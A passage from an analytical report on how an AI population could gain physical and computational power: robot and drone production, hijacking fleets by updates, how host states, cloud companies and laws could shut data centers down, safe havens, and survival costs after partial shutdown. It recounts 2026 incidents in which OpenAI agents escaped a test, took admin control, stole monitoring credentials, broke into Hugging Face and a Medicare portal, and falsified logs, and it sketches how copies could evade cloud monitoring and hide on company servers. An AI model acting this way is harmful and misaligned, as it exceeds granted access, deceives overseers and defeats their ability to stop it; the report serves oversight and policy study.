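Robots contain parts that cars do not, so weight is a poor guide. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, the precision gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong joint movement. Denain and Rivière calculated that today's entire output of suitable reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Elon Musk told analysts that "there is no existing supply chain" for Optimus, Interesting Engineering reports. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* describes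 the suppliers of many critical parts as being at an early stage.

Reducers are much easier to make than advanced chips, so this limit can rise. Denain and Rivière think supply could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if robots suddenly became useful enough to create huge demand. They expect the buildings to take less time. An American car plant can switch to a new product in 6 to 10 months, and Tesla's Shanghai factory went from groundbreaking to trial production in 8 months, though a new plant in the West usually takes two years or more.

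Denain and Rivière think that if such a surge in demand came at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Making 10 million a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, some 40,000 construction workers, and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run the plants. These workers could refuse, but few would have a reason to, since the robots would be a legal product for warehouses and homes.

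### Robots that build robots

Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a Forethought paper, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) consider what would happen if AI and robots ran them instead. They expect AI to first make human workers more productive by directing them, then run factories in which robots do all the work, and eventually use much smaller self-replicating machines. As the robot factories gained robots, they could build new ones faster.

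Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast factories could initially duplicate themselves by comparing what factories produce with what they are worth. US manufacturing in 2022 had physical capital worth about 2.1 times the value it added that year. If all that added value took the form of new factories and machines, the sector would need about two years to duplicate itself, or about 17 months if the new plants also started producing at once. They think better management by AI would shorten this to a year or less. Their estimate is loose, since later in the same appendix they expect real doubling times to start at "the order of a few years".

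A weakness of this method is that it treats a dollar's worth of frozen pizza as if it could become a dollar's worth of machine tools. Binder avoids the problem with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries in such a table could grow together, with each round of output supplying the materials and equipment for the next. Using US data for 402 industries in 2017, Binder found that a fully automated economy could double its output in about a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. Reinvesting only half the output would lengthen the doubling time to 20 months.

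That rate applies once the automated economy exists. Growth is slower before then because few robots exist today and the machine tools for making more are scarce. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again, while robot output goes from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

The main dispute is over his premise that machines could do every necessary job, which Cotra and Lee also disagree about. Binder replies that a few exceptions would matter little. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers displaced from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. This is a good answer about economic growth, but it assumes that displaced workers would agree to help. If an AI population wanted the output for itself, the people doing the last 5% of tasks could stop the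 other 95% by refusing to work.

### How long 13 doublings would take

An occupier would need about 160 million personnel to hold the whole world at the field manual's minimum ratio. Suppose it wanted humanoids to fill those posts, and that output grew from the 16,000 made in 2025. The number of doublings needed to reach 160 million a year is

log₂(160,000,000 / 16,000) ≈ 13.3

How long this takes depends on the doubling time. The last column below counts every humanoid made from 2025 on, assuming none wears out.

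| Doubling time | Years until output reaches 160 million a year | Years until the total made reaches 160 million |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 6.6 | 6.9 |
| One year | 13.3 | 12.8 |
| Two years | 26.6 | 23.5 |

Robot output would therefore reach 160 million a year in early 2032 if it kept doubling every six months, in the late 2030s if it doubled every year, and in the early 2050s if it doubled every two years. Denain and Rivière consider the recent six-month doubling anomalous because it started from a few hundred robots and many buyers were laboratories or wanted publicity. If output instead reached their figure of 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030 and then doubled annually, it would pass 160 million in 2036 or 2037.

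The starting number matters much less than the doubling time. Starting from the IFR's figure of 7,000 adds only 1.2 doublings. If one robot working around the clock could replace three guards on eight-hour shifts, that would remove only 1.6 doublings.

A rising growth rate would matter far more. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate doubles. If the first doubling took a year and the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, 13.3 doublings would take less than six years, compared with more than 13 at a constant rate. This timeline starts only once robots can build robots without human help, so it excludes the years needed to reach that point.

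Drone production starts from a much higher base of 16 million a year. Reaching 160 million would take 3.3 doublings, or about nine years on the recent trend, but Denain and Rivière think 100 to 200 million a year is achievable by the end of 2030 after a surge in demand. Because drones cannot search a house or guard prisoners, an AI population could have the machines to kill people or keep them away from its sites years before it had the machines to police cities.

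### Magnets, tools and permits

Robot production can grow exponentially only if the supply of materials keeps up. Robot joints need strong magnets made with rare earths. Manufacturers add small amounts of the "heavy" rare earths, mainly dysprosium and terbium, so that the magnets keep their strength when hot. Alden estimates in *The Robot Boom Has a Magnet Problem* that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 12% of the world's current supply of heavy rare earths and about a tenth of the supply of the main light ones. By the same estimate, making 160 million a year would take almost twice the current supply of the heavy ones and about 1.7 times that of the light ones, leaving nothing for electric cars or wind turbines.

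Robot makers can use less rare-earth magnet material. Motors with ordinary ferrite magnets have to be about 30% heavier for the same strength, which is acceptable in a hip but awkward in a finger. Higher gear ratios also allow smaller magnets but require more precise gears. Chinese companies, which have cheap magnets, tend to use large motors and little gearing, while Western companies tend to use smaller motors and more gearing. Alden therefore doubts that gear reducers are the bottleneck in the West. Being able to choose between gears and magnets helps at a few million robots a year, but at 160 million a year, production of both would have to grow enormously.

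China refines roughly 90% of the rare earth magnets that go into robot joints, according to The Next Web's *The hardest problem in physical AI may be the magnet, not the model*. This lets the Chinese government slow robot production elsewhere, and it has already put export controls on heavy rare earths. That leverage would be a much weaker check on an AI population whose factories were in China.

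Permits are another limit that intelligence does not remove. *Heretical thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado* summarizes the economist's argument that land-use rules and obstacles to energy and transport projects have held back growth despite decades of progress in computing. By Denain and Rivière's ratio, making 160 million humanoids a year would take about 320 plants the size of the one in Texas, plus the mines and power stations to supply them. Governments would almost certainly notice that many plants and could refuse to approve them. Binder expects refusals to cause little more than delay, because a state that banned the factories would see its neighbor get rich from them. If output doubled every year in both states, a rival that started two years earlier would produce four times as much, and that output could be weapons. If governments approve the plants for this reason, permits will not protect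 people from an AI population whose factories look like everyone else's.

### How AI could come to direct machines that people built

Most of those robots would belong to people, but an AI population might be able to use them instead of building a separate force. The simplest way would be for people to give it control. Cold Takes predicts that companies and armies will eventually let AI operate large numbers of cars, robots, drones and aircraft, in which case AI would not need to hack them. Humanoids that now need a human teleoperator would be easy to hand over, since their makers hope to replace that person with software.

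Remote updates are a second route. Manufacturers send new software to machines long after selling them, so whoever controls the update service may be able to change how a whole fleet behaves. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It disrupted airlines and hospitals within hours, and technicians had to repair many of the computers in person. Robots from one maker could share the same weakness. Denain and Rivière put Unitree's share of the market for four-legged robots at about 40%.

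Tampering could also happen earlier, in the factory. Karnofsky suggests that people might, perhaps unknowingly, help AI systems manufacture robots with hidden means of access. Older machines may also be vulnerable. Digital Watch's *Robotics industry sets out key trends for 2026* describes factories linking their office computing with the systems that run their machinery, so an intruder in one may be able to reach the other.

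People could limit all of this by buying from several makers, testing updates on a few machines before installing them on the rest, and keeping off switches that work without software. On-site override works best on machines that stay in one place, such as a factory arm whose power a worker can cut, and it is not possible for an armed drone in flight. Most humanoids run for only a few hours before they need a charger, which somebody could unplug. In gradual disempowerment, the switches would still work, but an owner who profits from what the machines do has no reason to use them.

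### Weapons that still need human hands

Most weapons need people to load them. Crews put each shell into a towed howitzer by hand, and the US Abrams tank has a crew member who loads the gun. Ground crews hang bombs and missiles on aircraft and remove the safety pins. Soldiers usually attach the explosive and the battery to a small attack drone before they launch it.

Some weapons load themselves until their onboard ammunition runs out. Sweden's Archer howitzer can fire 21 shells from its magazine while the crew stays in the cab, and Russian tanks have automatic loaders, but people refill both. A warship can fire dozens of missiles from its launch cells without anyone touching them, but a crane normally reloads the cells in port.

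Fewer weapons need a person to fire them. The Phalanx gun on many warships can find, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself once the crew switches on that mode. US land-based nuclear missiles stand ready in their silos for years, but launching one requires at least two officers to turn keys at the same time.

Requiring a person to fire a weapon protects people only if that person knows what the target is. In March 2003, a US Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado, killing both airmen, after its computer classified the aircraft as an enemy missile. Soldiers decided to fire, with little time and wrong information from the command system.

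The need for people to load weapons is a stronger check on an AI population in a long war than in a first strike. If the AIs gained control of weapons that were already loaded, they could fire them without asking anyone to load more, and the people who had loaded them would have thought they were doing routine work. To keep firing, the AIs would need either robots that could load the weapons or thousands of people who would go on loading them after learning whom the weapons were killing.

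## A host state's power over the data centers on its soil

A data center stays in one place, so a government that wants to stop the AI running inside it knows where to send the police. The host state, meaning the state where the data center stands, has authority over the roads, power lines and cables that serve the building, and over the people who work there. Since chips stop without power, this authority may be the strongest check humans have on a large AI population. But somebody first has to notice that an AI system is misbehaving, trace it to particular machines and find a law that allows a shutdown. Officials then have to switch the machines off and keep them off.

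### Where the machines are

The largest AI data centers are about as hard to hide as power stations. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, first as of November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment, followed by xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis with 946 MW and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, with 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI finds these sites through satellite images, permits and company announcements, and sometimes estimates their power from the cooling equipment visible outside. A government could also check electricity bills and send inspectors.

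Data centers under 100 MW are harder to find, but they could still run enough copies to matter to the argument from numbers. An Nvidia H100 chip needs about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server, so 100 MW would power about 77,000 of them. At Karnofsky's figure of 10^14 operations per second for each copy, those chips could run roughly 770,000 copies at full speed.

Two countries host most of the world's AI compute. In May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI. The rest is spread across many countries. University of Oxford researchers counted 132 cloud regions (clusters of large, linked data centers) with AI chips in 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The United States had 26, China 22 and the European Union 27. Brazil was the only host in South America, and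 South Africa the only one in Africa. The census covered nine public cloud companies, so it left out private sites such as Colossus 2.

A state with no AI data centers has nothing to shut down and can only block network traffic at its borders. Many states are close to this position, since the United States accounts for an estimated 87% of the world's cloud computing exports, according to the World Bank.

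The company that runs a data center may also be subject to a second government's orders. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* examined 775 data center projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48% of them, weighted by investment. The US government might therefore be able to order these companies to shut down data centers abroad, even though it has no police there. The host state could still cut a data center's electricity, but it might need the American operator's help to cut off one customer without disrupting the others.

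### What cloud companies can see

Cloud companies rent out computers to many AI developers, so they could notice trouble before a government does. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes using them as intermediaries, much as governments require banks to check customers' identities and stop suspicious payments. Cloud companies would keep their systems secure, record who uses how much compute, check customers' claims, and cut off those who break the rules. The proposal includes disabling an AI system that behaves like a computer worm, a program that spreads by copying itself.

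A cloud company can probably tell from bills and basic technical data how much compute a customer uses and whether the customer is training a model or running one. Unless it can look at the customer's code and data, it can't tell what data the customer trains on or which tests the customer has run. This is a serious limit for overseeing an AI population, because a million copies planning an attack could look much the same on a bill as a million copies answering customer emails. The copies could also rent machines through many small accounts. Heim and colleagues list evasion as an unsolved problem, along with the risk that AI work moves to countries with weaker oversight.

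Market concentration helps a government more. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A government could contact five companies in an afternoon, but not the 5,427 data centers of all kinds that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts in the United States. Contacting only the leading AI laboratories would miss a lot of compute, since most of it probably does not go to them, according to Epoch AI.

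A drawback of concentration is that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft develop AI themselves, so in some cases the company reporting a problem would be the one that caused it. Two incidents in 2026 tested how well such self-reporting works.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI had received warnings. According to OpenAI's technical report, in late May one of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

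On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. The responders took the service offline and fixed several weaknesses, and OpenAI resumed hacking tests on July 7. Agents were on the public internet again by July 8, and they broke into Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack. The company did not know which model was behind it and had told the police. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 OpenAI received a new alert about its own test, and on July 20 the two companies found the same stolen credentials in both investigations. OpenAI stopped the test that day and announced on July 21 that its models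 were responsible (OpenAI, 2026).

Hugging Face ended the intrusion two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. It could defend its own systems without knowing who was attacking them, but stopping the attacker at its source required that knowledge. By the time OpenAI told Hugging Face that its models were responsible, the breach had been over for a week.

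Both steps also depended on tools that a hostile AI population might be able to interfere with. Hugging Face used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. Commercial AI models had refused to help because the logs contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face ran an openly available model on its own machines. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents had obtained 956 stored secrets from OpenAI, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

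### The Medicare portal

The second case took much longer. Early on June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI had recorded the incident by August 12, during a review of billions of past agent runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on government emails that the responsible minister released in November.

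OpenAI emailed a public address for security tips at 2:42 a.m. on September 10. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, noticed the message about 36 hours later. Its staff confirmed the weakness on September 15 and took the portal offline at 6 p.m. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident on September 19. OpenAI reported no sign that the agent had reached patient records.

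| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion begins | July 11 | June 19 |
| OpenAI identifies its agents as the cause | 9 days later | up to 54 days later |
| The victim learns who was responsible | 9 days later | 84 days later |
| Shutdown | 9 days later (the test) | 88 days later (the portal) |

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted more facts. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The government is considering a duty to report such incidents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI would support it.

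A reporting duty might have removed most of the 29 days between OpenAI's record and its email. It would not have shortened the 54 days before that, because OpenAI had not yet noticed anything to report. Taking the portal offline protected only Australia's computer. Only OpenAI, or the state hosting the machines that ran the agent, could switch those machines off.

Neither case involved an AI population trying to take power. The agents at Hugging Face were looking for answers to their test, and agents planning something larger would have more reason to hide. But companies and governments now know to look for this behavior, so they might trace the next incident faster.

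### Finding a law that fits

Once officials know which machines to stop, they need the authority to stop them. Legislatures wrote most of the available powers for other purposes.

Texas Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, comes closest to an off switch. It covers customers with an electricity demand of at least 75 MW, which includes most large AI data centers. Those that connect to the grid after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut their supply when the grid operator has to impose blackouts. In an earlier stage of an emergency, the operator can tell a data center to use less power from the grid or switch to its own generators, which lets it comply without shutting down any chips. The law is meant to protect the grid, and it does not authorize officials to disconnect a site because they fear the AI inside it.

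The European Union's AI Act focuses on models and the market. The European Commission can demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them, and require a company to reduce serious risks or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act scheduled these powers to begin in August 2026. They could be effective against a product with millions of European users, but the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. That exemption probably covers an internal prototype like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. Withdrawing a model from the market also doesn't require a company to switch off the machines that run it.

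American presidents have broader emergency powers, but each one has conditions. Under the Federal Power Act, the president can declare a grid security emergency after, for example, a cyberattack on the power system. The energy secretary can then issue orders to protect the grid, but they expire after 15 days unless renewed. The Communications Act lets a president close wire communication facilities in wartime or under threat of war, but it is unclear whether a court would count a data center as one. A president who acted without clear authority from a statute could lose in court, as Harry Truman did in 1952, when the Supreme Court ruled that he could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War.

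Police can use ordinary criminal law if an AI system has broken into computers. A judge can issue a warrant to search or seize servers, and in 2021 a federal court in Texas let the FBI remotely remove hackers' software from hundreds of privately owned computers. But a warrant has to identify what the police may search or seize, so it works better for one rack of servers than for an AI population spread across thousands of customers' accounts.

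California nearly enacted a law designed for this problem in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully. It would also have required companies running big computing clusters to be able to fully shut down the machines a customer used to train or run such models.

In June 2026, US export controls kept Anthropic's Fable 5, a leading model, offline for 18 days, Tom's Hardware reports. *The Sovereignty Paradox*, by the investment firm Axon Partners Group, states that the controls made Anthropic switch off its two most capable models for users worldwide. A government can therefore take a model offline without sending anyone to a data center if the developer cooperates. The case is weaker evidence that a government could stop an AI population running without its developer's permission, because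 Anthropic knew where its models were and controlled the service people used to reach them.

### Switching it off and keeping it off

The physical work is simple at a single site. A utility can open the circuit breakers at the substation that supplies it, though backup generators may keep the chips running for a day or two. Technicians can cut the data cables, which isolates the AI almost immediately without damaging the equipment. Police could get both done within hours if the staff cooperated.

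OpenAI had all of these advantages and still took more than a week to stop every copy of one family of models. It stopped the hacking test on July 20, and by July 23 staff had reported that everything using the family was shut down. On July 25 the company stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible for the breach. It then found another version in the family still running and shut that down on July 29. Cutting the power would have been faster than this selective shutdown, but it would also have stopped everything else on the same machines. A government would face the same choice, with less knowledge of what was running where.

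Keeping a system off can be harder than stopping it, as OpenAI found after it resumed its hacking tests on July 7. A host state would face pressure to restart from the owner, its customers and perhaps the courts. It would also have to find copies stored elsewhere, including any in countries that refused to help. After the breach, OpenAI encrypted its copies of the research model and restricted access to them, which works if the company has found every copy.

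### When a shutdown is worth its cost

Officials may have the evidence, the legal authority and the bolt cutters and still hesitate, because a shutdown is expensive and may turn out to have been unnecessary. A simple rule compares the two risks. Let *p* be the chance of a disaster if the AI keeps running, *L* the loss it would cause, and *C* the cost of shutting the AI down. If a shutdown would certainly prevent the disaster, it is worth doing when

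*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*.

Suppose an AI disaster would cost $10 trillion. If few people depend on the AI, shutting it down might cost $50 billion, and the government should do so once the chance of disaster exceeds 0.5%. If hospitals, banks and power companies all run on it, a shutdown might cost $2 trillion, and the threshold rises to 20%. A 5% chance of disaster would justify a shutdown in the first case but not the second. Dependence on the AI can therefore delay a shutdown even when officials are careful, honest and well informed.

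The threshold rises further if a shutdown might fail. If the shutdown has a chance *q* of preventing the disaster, the condition becomes *p* > *C*/(*qL*). If copies running abroad reduce *q* to one half, the two thresholds double to 1% and 40%.

Under this rule, a larger possible loss justifies a shutdown at a lower probability. Permanent loss of human control could be far worse than a $10 trillion disaster. If people valued avoiding it at $1,000 trillion, even a $2 trillion shutdown would be worthwhile at a 0.2% chance. A threshold that low would reduce delay, but it would be hard to apply because nobody can reliably tell a 0.1% chance of an unprecedented event from a 1% chance. It would also produce many false alarms. If a government always acted at a 0.5% chance, 199 out of 200 shutdowns would be unnecessary on average. Voters would see the cost of every shutdown but not the disaster that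 a rare justified one prevented.

Even when a shutdown would cause little disruption, people may not order one. OpenAI's staff let the test continue on June 27, although stopping it would have caused little more than a delay. They apparently did not think the danger was serious. Services Australia, by contrast, took its portal offline on the day it confirmed the weakness, even though it had rated the incident low impact. Few people needed the portal urgently, so officials did not have to be very worried to switch it off.

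Governments could lower *C* in advance by making sure that no essential service relies on a single model. The 18 days without Fable 5 were tolerable partly because customers could use other models. But this works only if the substitutes are safe. If officials suspected that several companies' systems were cooperating, they would have to shut them all down, and the cost would return to roughly that of the $2 trillion case.

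### Sabotage by other states

If a host state did not act against a dangerous AI project on its soil, a rival state might. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that major powers can already disable each other's AI projects. A state could sabotage a rival's project before it was finished if it feared that the rival might lose control of the AI or use it to dominate everyone else. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

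Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions that states could take. It begins with spying on developers' messages and devices, followed by secret sabotage, such as making a training run go subtly wrong. Next come open cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants, and then physical attacks on the same targets. At the top, states attack many data centers at once or threaten things unrelated to AI. They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary because cyberattacks can do enough damage.

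The argument by Hendrycks and colleagues depends on large data centers being hard to defend. Nobody can currently protect a building above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building a data center underground could take three to five times as long and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and saboteurs could still get in during construction. To keep data centers vulnerable, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states agree not to fortify them. They also recommend building data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and allowing inspections, so that rivals could tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service.

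If a rival state sabotages the data centers, the host state loses the AI services it depends on, while the rival mainly risks retaliation. So dependence that makes the host hesitate to shut them down might do little to restrain the rival. But retaliation from a nuclear-armed state could do far more than $2 trillion in damage, so the rival might need even stronger evidence than the host would before bombing anything.

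The strategy works better against a single giant training project than against an AI population that is already at work. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to spare data centers that only serve consumers, but an AI population could be running in those buildings. Destroying the ten largest sites might stop a rival from training its next model but leave millions of copies of the current one running elsewhere.

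Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine is a small example of how a service can survive an attack on a data center if it can run elsewhere. According to Microsoft, one of Russia's early cruise missile strikes hit a Ukrainian government data center. A week before the invasion, Ukraine's parliament had changed the law to let ministries move their data to commercial clouds, and the ministries kept working partly by using data centers in other European countries.

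In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, so that it could survive a conflict and an enemy would gain less by starting one. Spare sites and independent power supplies would protect American AI from a foreign attack, but they would also make it harder for the government to switch off an AI population that had learned to use them.

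## Safe havens and gaps between jurisdictions

A government could switch off every data center in its territory and still leave copies of an AI running abroad, where its police and courts have no authority. A safe haven is a place where compute can run beyond the reach of the states that want it shut down.

Another state may refuse to help because it distrusts the government that is asking. It may agree and then take months over the paperwork. Or it may keep asking for more evidence because it earns rent and taxes from the data center or gets useful research from the AI. Even in a country whose government wants to help, copies may run unnoticed on ordinary companies' servers, or on machines whose legal owners are secretly acting for the AI.

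### The AI headquarters

Karnofsky's "AI headquarters" could use any of these gaps. He argues in Cold Takes that once the AI population's hostility became obvious, humans could attack or shut down the few areas where most of the servers stand. Before then, the AI systems would need property they control, where they can run servers and factories, do research and build military equipment. Human allies could buy it for them, a company could house it unknowingly, or a government could agree to protect it. The AI systems could also combine these methods, for example by hiding on a company's servers until they had recruited or threatened enough powerful people to gain some military resources.

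The headquarters then grows by earning money and buying more property and computing power. Eventually it has enough weapons and human allies that governments hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries. Karnofsky thinks people might see that the AI systems there wanted autonomy and were doing some unethical things without knowing how serious the threat was. The copies could occupy a small space, perhaps underground, or spread across many headquarters. Once they were strong enough to attack, AI systems elsewhere would join in. People could shut down the ones they caught, but would then struggle to get useful work out of their own servers and robots.

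The middle stage of this plan looks the hardest. A headquarters that only runs software can look like any other rented server room, but one that makes weapons needs deliveries, workers and permits, which Lee expected to expose it. It would have to get through that stage before it had the weapons to deter anyone. A willing state could help conceal it, so the plan depends heavily on finding one.

### HavenCo

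The best-documented attempt to put computers beyond the law is HavenCo, whose history Grimmelmann (2012) tells in *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law*. In 2000, American entrepreneurs put servers on a Second World War antiaircraft platform seven miles off the British coast. Roy Bates, a former pirate radio broadcaster, had occupied the platform in the 1960s and declared it the Principality of Sealand. HavenCo offered to host material that was illegal elsewhere. It stopped operating in 2008.

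The dot-com crash did more to cut Sealand's network links than any government did, and no navy shut HavenCo down. Sealand was never self-sufficient, and when it caught fire in 2006, a British rescue helicopter and a firefighting tug came to help. When HavenCo's business faltered, Sealand allegedly nationalized it. HavenCo's founders knew that a host can change its laws, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sealand and HavenCo Part IV* gives this worry as one reason they had left the Caribbean island of Anguilla. But Sealand had no institutions that could hold its ruling family to a promise.

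Grimmelmann concludes that HavenCo failed because it had too little law rather than too much. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sealand and HavenCo Part V* (2011), he contrasts Sealand, HavenCo's host, with Kinakuta, a fictional sultanate in a Neal Stephenson novel that has a substantial population and enough oil to stand up to other nations. An AI population would face the same choice between a tiny state too weak to protect it and a strong one that can seize its servers. However, it might be a better tenant than HavenCo was, because it could pay for its hosting and do the host's research. A host that came to depend on this work would find it hard to evict the AIs.

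### Bulletproof hosts and slow courts

Criminals have had more success in ordinary countries. "Bulletproof" hosting companies rent out servers and ignore complaints and police requests. One of them, CyberBunker, operated from a former NATO bunker in Germany until hundreds of police raided it in September 2019. The bunker gave it little protection because it was in a country whose government wanted it closed.

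Companies based in less cooperative states are harder to shut down. In February 2025, the United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on Zservers, a Russian host that ransomware gangs used. Sanctions freeze a company's assets in the countries that impose them and forbid people there from doing business with it. Dutch police took 127 of Zservers' machines in Amsterdam offline but could not do the same in Russia. The United States sanctioned another Russian host, Aeza, that July. In November it also sanctioned Hypercore, a company registered in Britain that it called a front for Aeza. Sanctions had made the business harder and more expensive to run but had not stopped it.

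Even friendly states can be slow to help each other's police. Police who want evidence from abroad normally send a formal request under a mutual legal assistance treaty, and in 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama estimated that the United States took about ten months on average to answer one. A one-terabyte AI model could cross a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes. Many governments now have round-the-clock contact points that can ask each other to preserve computer data, and British and American investigators can request some data directly from companies in the other country. These arrangements make collecting evidence faster, but they don't let one country's police switch off a machine in another.

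### Data embassies

Some governments create legal exceptions on purpose. Estonia keeps copies of important government databases in a Luxembourg data center, and a 2017 agreement protects them from search, much as if they were in an embassy. Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025 that would go further. It would let a foreign state run a data center in Saudi Arabia for its own use and under its own law, and would let private companies host data there under a foreign country's law.

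A data embassy usually gives two states some power over the same machines, since the guest state can order a shutdown and the host still controls the electricity. It becomes a haven if the guest refuses to act and the host feels bound by their agreement. In a real emergency the host would probably break the agreement, but it might lose days while lawyers and diplomats argued.

### Orbital data centers

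Several companies plan to put data centers in orbit, where no state has police. Starcloud, an American start-up, launched a satellite carrying one Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025. Google plans to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. In January 2026, SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to operate up to a million data center satellites.

Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it in orbit, and states must authorize and supervise what their private companies do in space. The US government could therefore order an American operator to shut its satellites down. An operator might look for a more lenient state of registration, as shipowners do, but it would still need a rocket, and only a few countries can launch satellites in large numbers. Under a 1972 convention, any state that launches a satellite,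 arranges the launch, or provides the territory or launch site is liable for damage the satellite causes.

The order is harder to enforce in orbit, because no utility can cut the power to a satellite's solar panels and the operator has to send a command. If a hostile AI had locked the operator out, a state could try jamming the satellites' links or shooting them down, which would scatter debris. The Volokh Conspiracy discusses the space station in William Gibson's novels that serves as a data haven. The station is about as far away as the Moon, so it is safe from annoyed people on Earth but has slow connections. Satellites in low orbit avoid the delay, but states can reach them more easily.

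Nobody can easily replace a failed chip in orbit, and satellites in low orbit typically work for about five years. An orbital AI population would therefore need regular launches to survive, and states could stop it by blocking them. There is also very little computing power in orbit so far. Starcloud's H100 could run about ten copies, based on Karnofsky's figure for running one.

### Rogue replication

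*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), by the AI evaluation organization METR, considered whether AI agents outside human control could pay for their own compute and grow into a population that authorities could not shut down. It found no decisive barrier, and it took seriously the possibility that such a population could do the work of thousands or even millions of people. The analysis relied on estimates and conversations with experts, so it supports the possibility but does not demonstrate that any AI could do this.

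*RepliBench* (2025), by the UK's AI Security Institute, separately tested some of the skills needed for self-replication. Given ten tries at each task, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a success rate above 50% in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and in 9 of 20 on their hardest versions. Models struggled to pass identity checks and to keep copies of themselves running reliably. *RepliBench* concluded that these models from early 2025 posed no credible threat of self-replication, but much more capable models have appeared since.

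The nearly 700 OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Agents also "routinely attempted to cheat" on METR's hardest tests, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. Both findings make it more plausible that AI systems could fake ordinary work on a company's servers, as Karnofsky suggests. But cheating on a test is much easier than maintaining a hidden base. OpenAI could stop the Hugging Face agents by ending its own test, because they had not found a way to keep running without its computers.

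### What five million copies would need

Suppose existing compute could run 100 million copies and cooperating states shut down 95% of it. The remaining five million copies would need 500,000 chips at ten copies per H100, and these would use about 650 megawatts. The chips could all be in one data center that uses less power than the largest AI data center, or they could be split into 650 separate groups using one megawatt each.

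Reaching 95% would be difficult. The table divides the copies among countries by Epoch AI's 2025 shares of GPU performance, which were 75% for the United States and 15% for China.

| States that shut down their compute | Copies left running |
|---|---|
| United States only | 25 million |
| Every state except China | 15 million |
| United States and China | 10 million |
| United States, China and half of the rest | 5 million |

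The survivors could keep going cheaply. If 9% of their chips failed each year, replacing those 45,000 chips would cost $1.35 billion at $30,000 each. Electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour would add about $460 million. The total would be $1.8 billion a year, or about a dollar a day per copy, before buildings and technicians. Copies that could do the work of engineers would easily earn that if they found customers, who might not know whom they were hiring.

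Growing back to 100 million would be much harder, because it would take another 9.5 million chips of the same kind. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, made a median estimate that smugglers brought 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. If the AI population bought *S* chips a year this way and a fraction *f* of its chips failed each year, its stock would level off when losses equaled purchases:

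*N* = *S*/*f* = 140,000/0.09 ≈ 1.6 million chips

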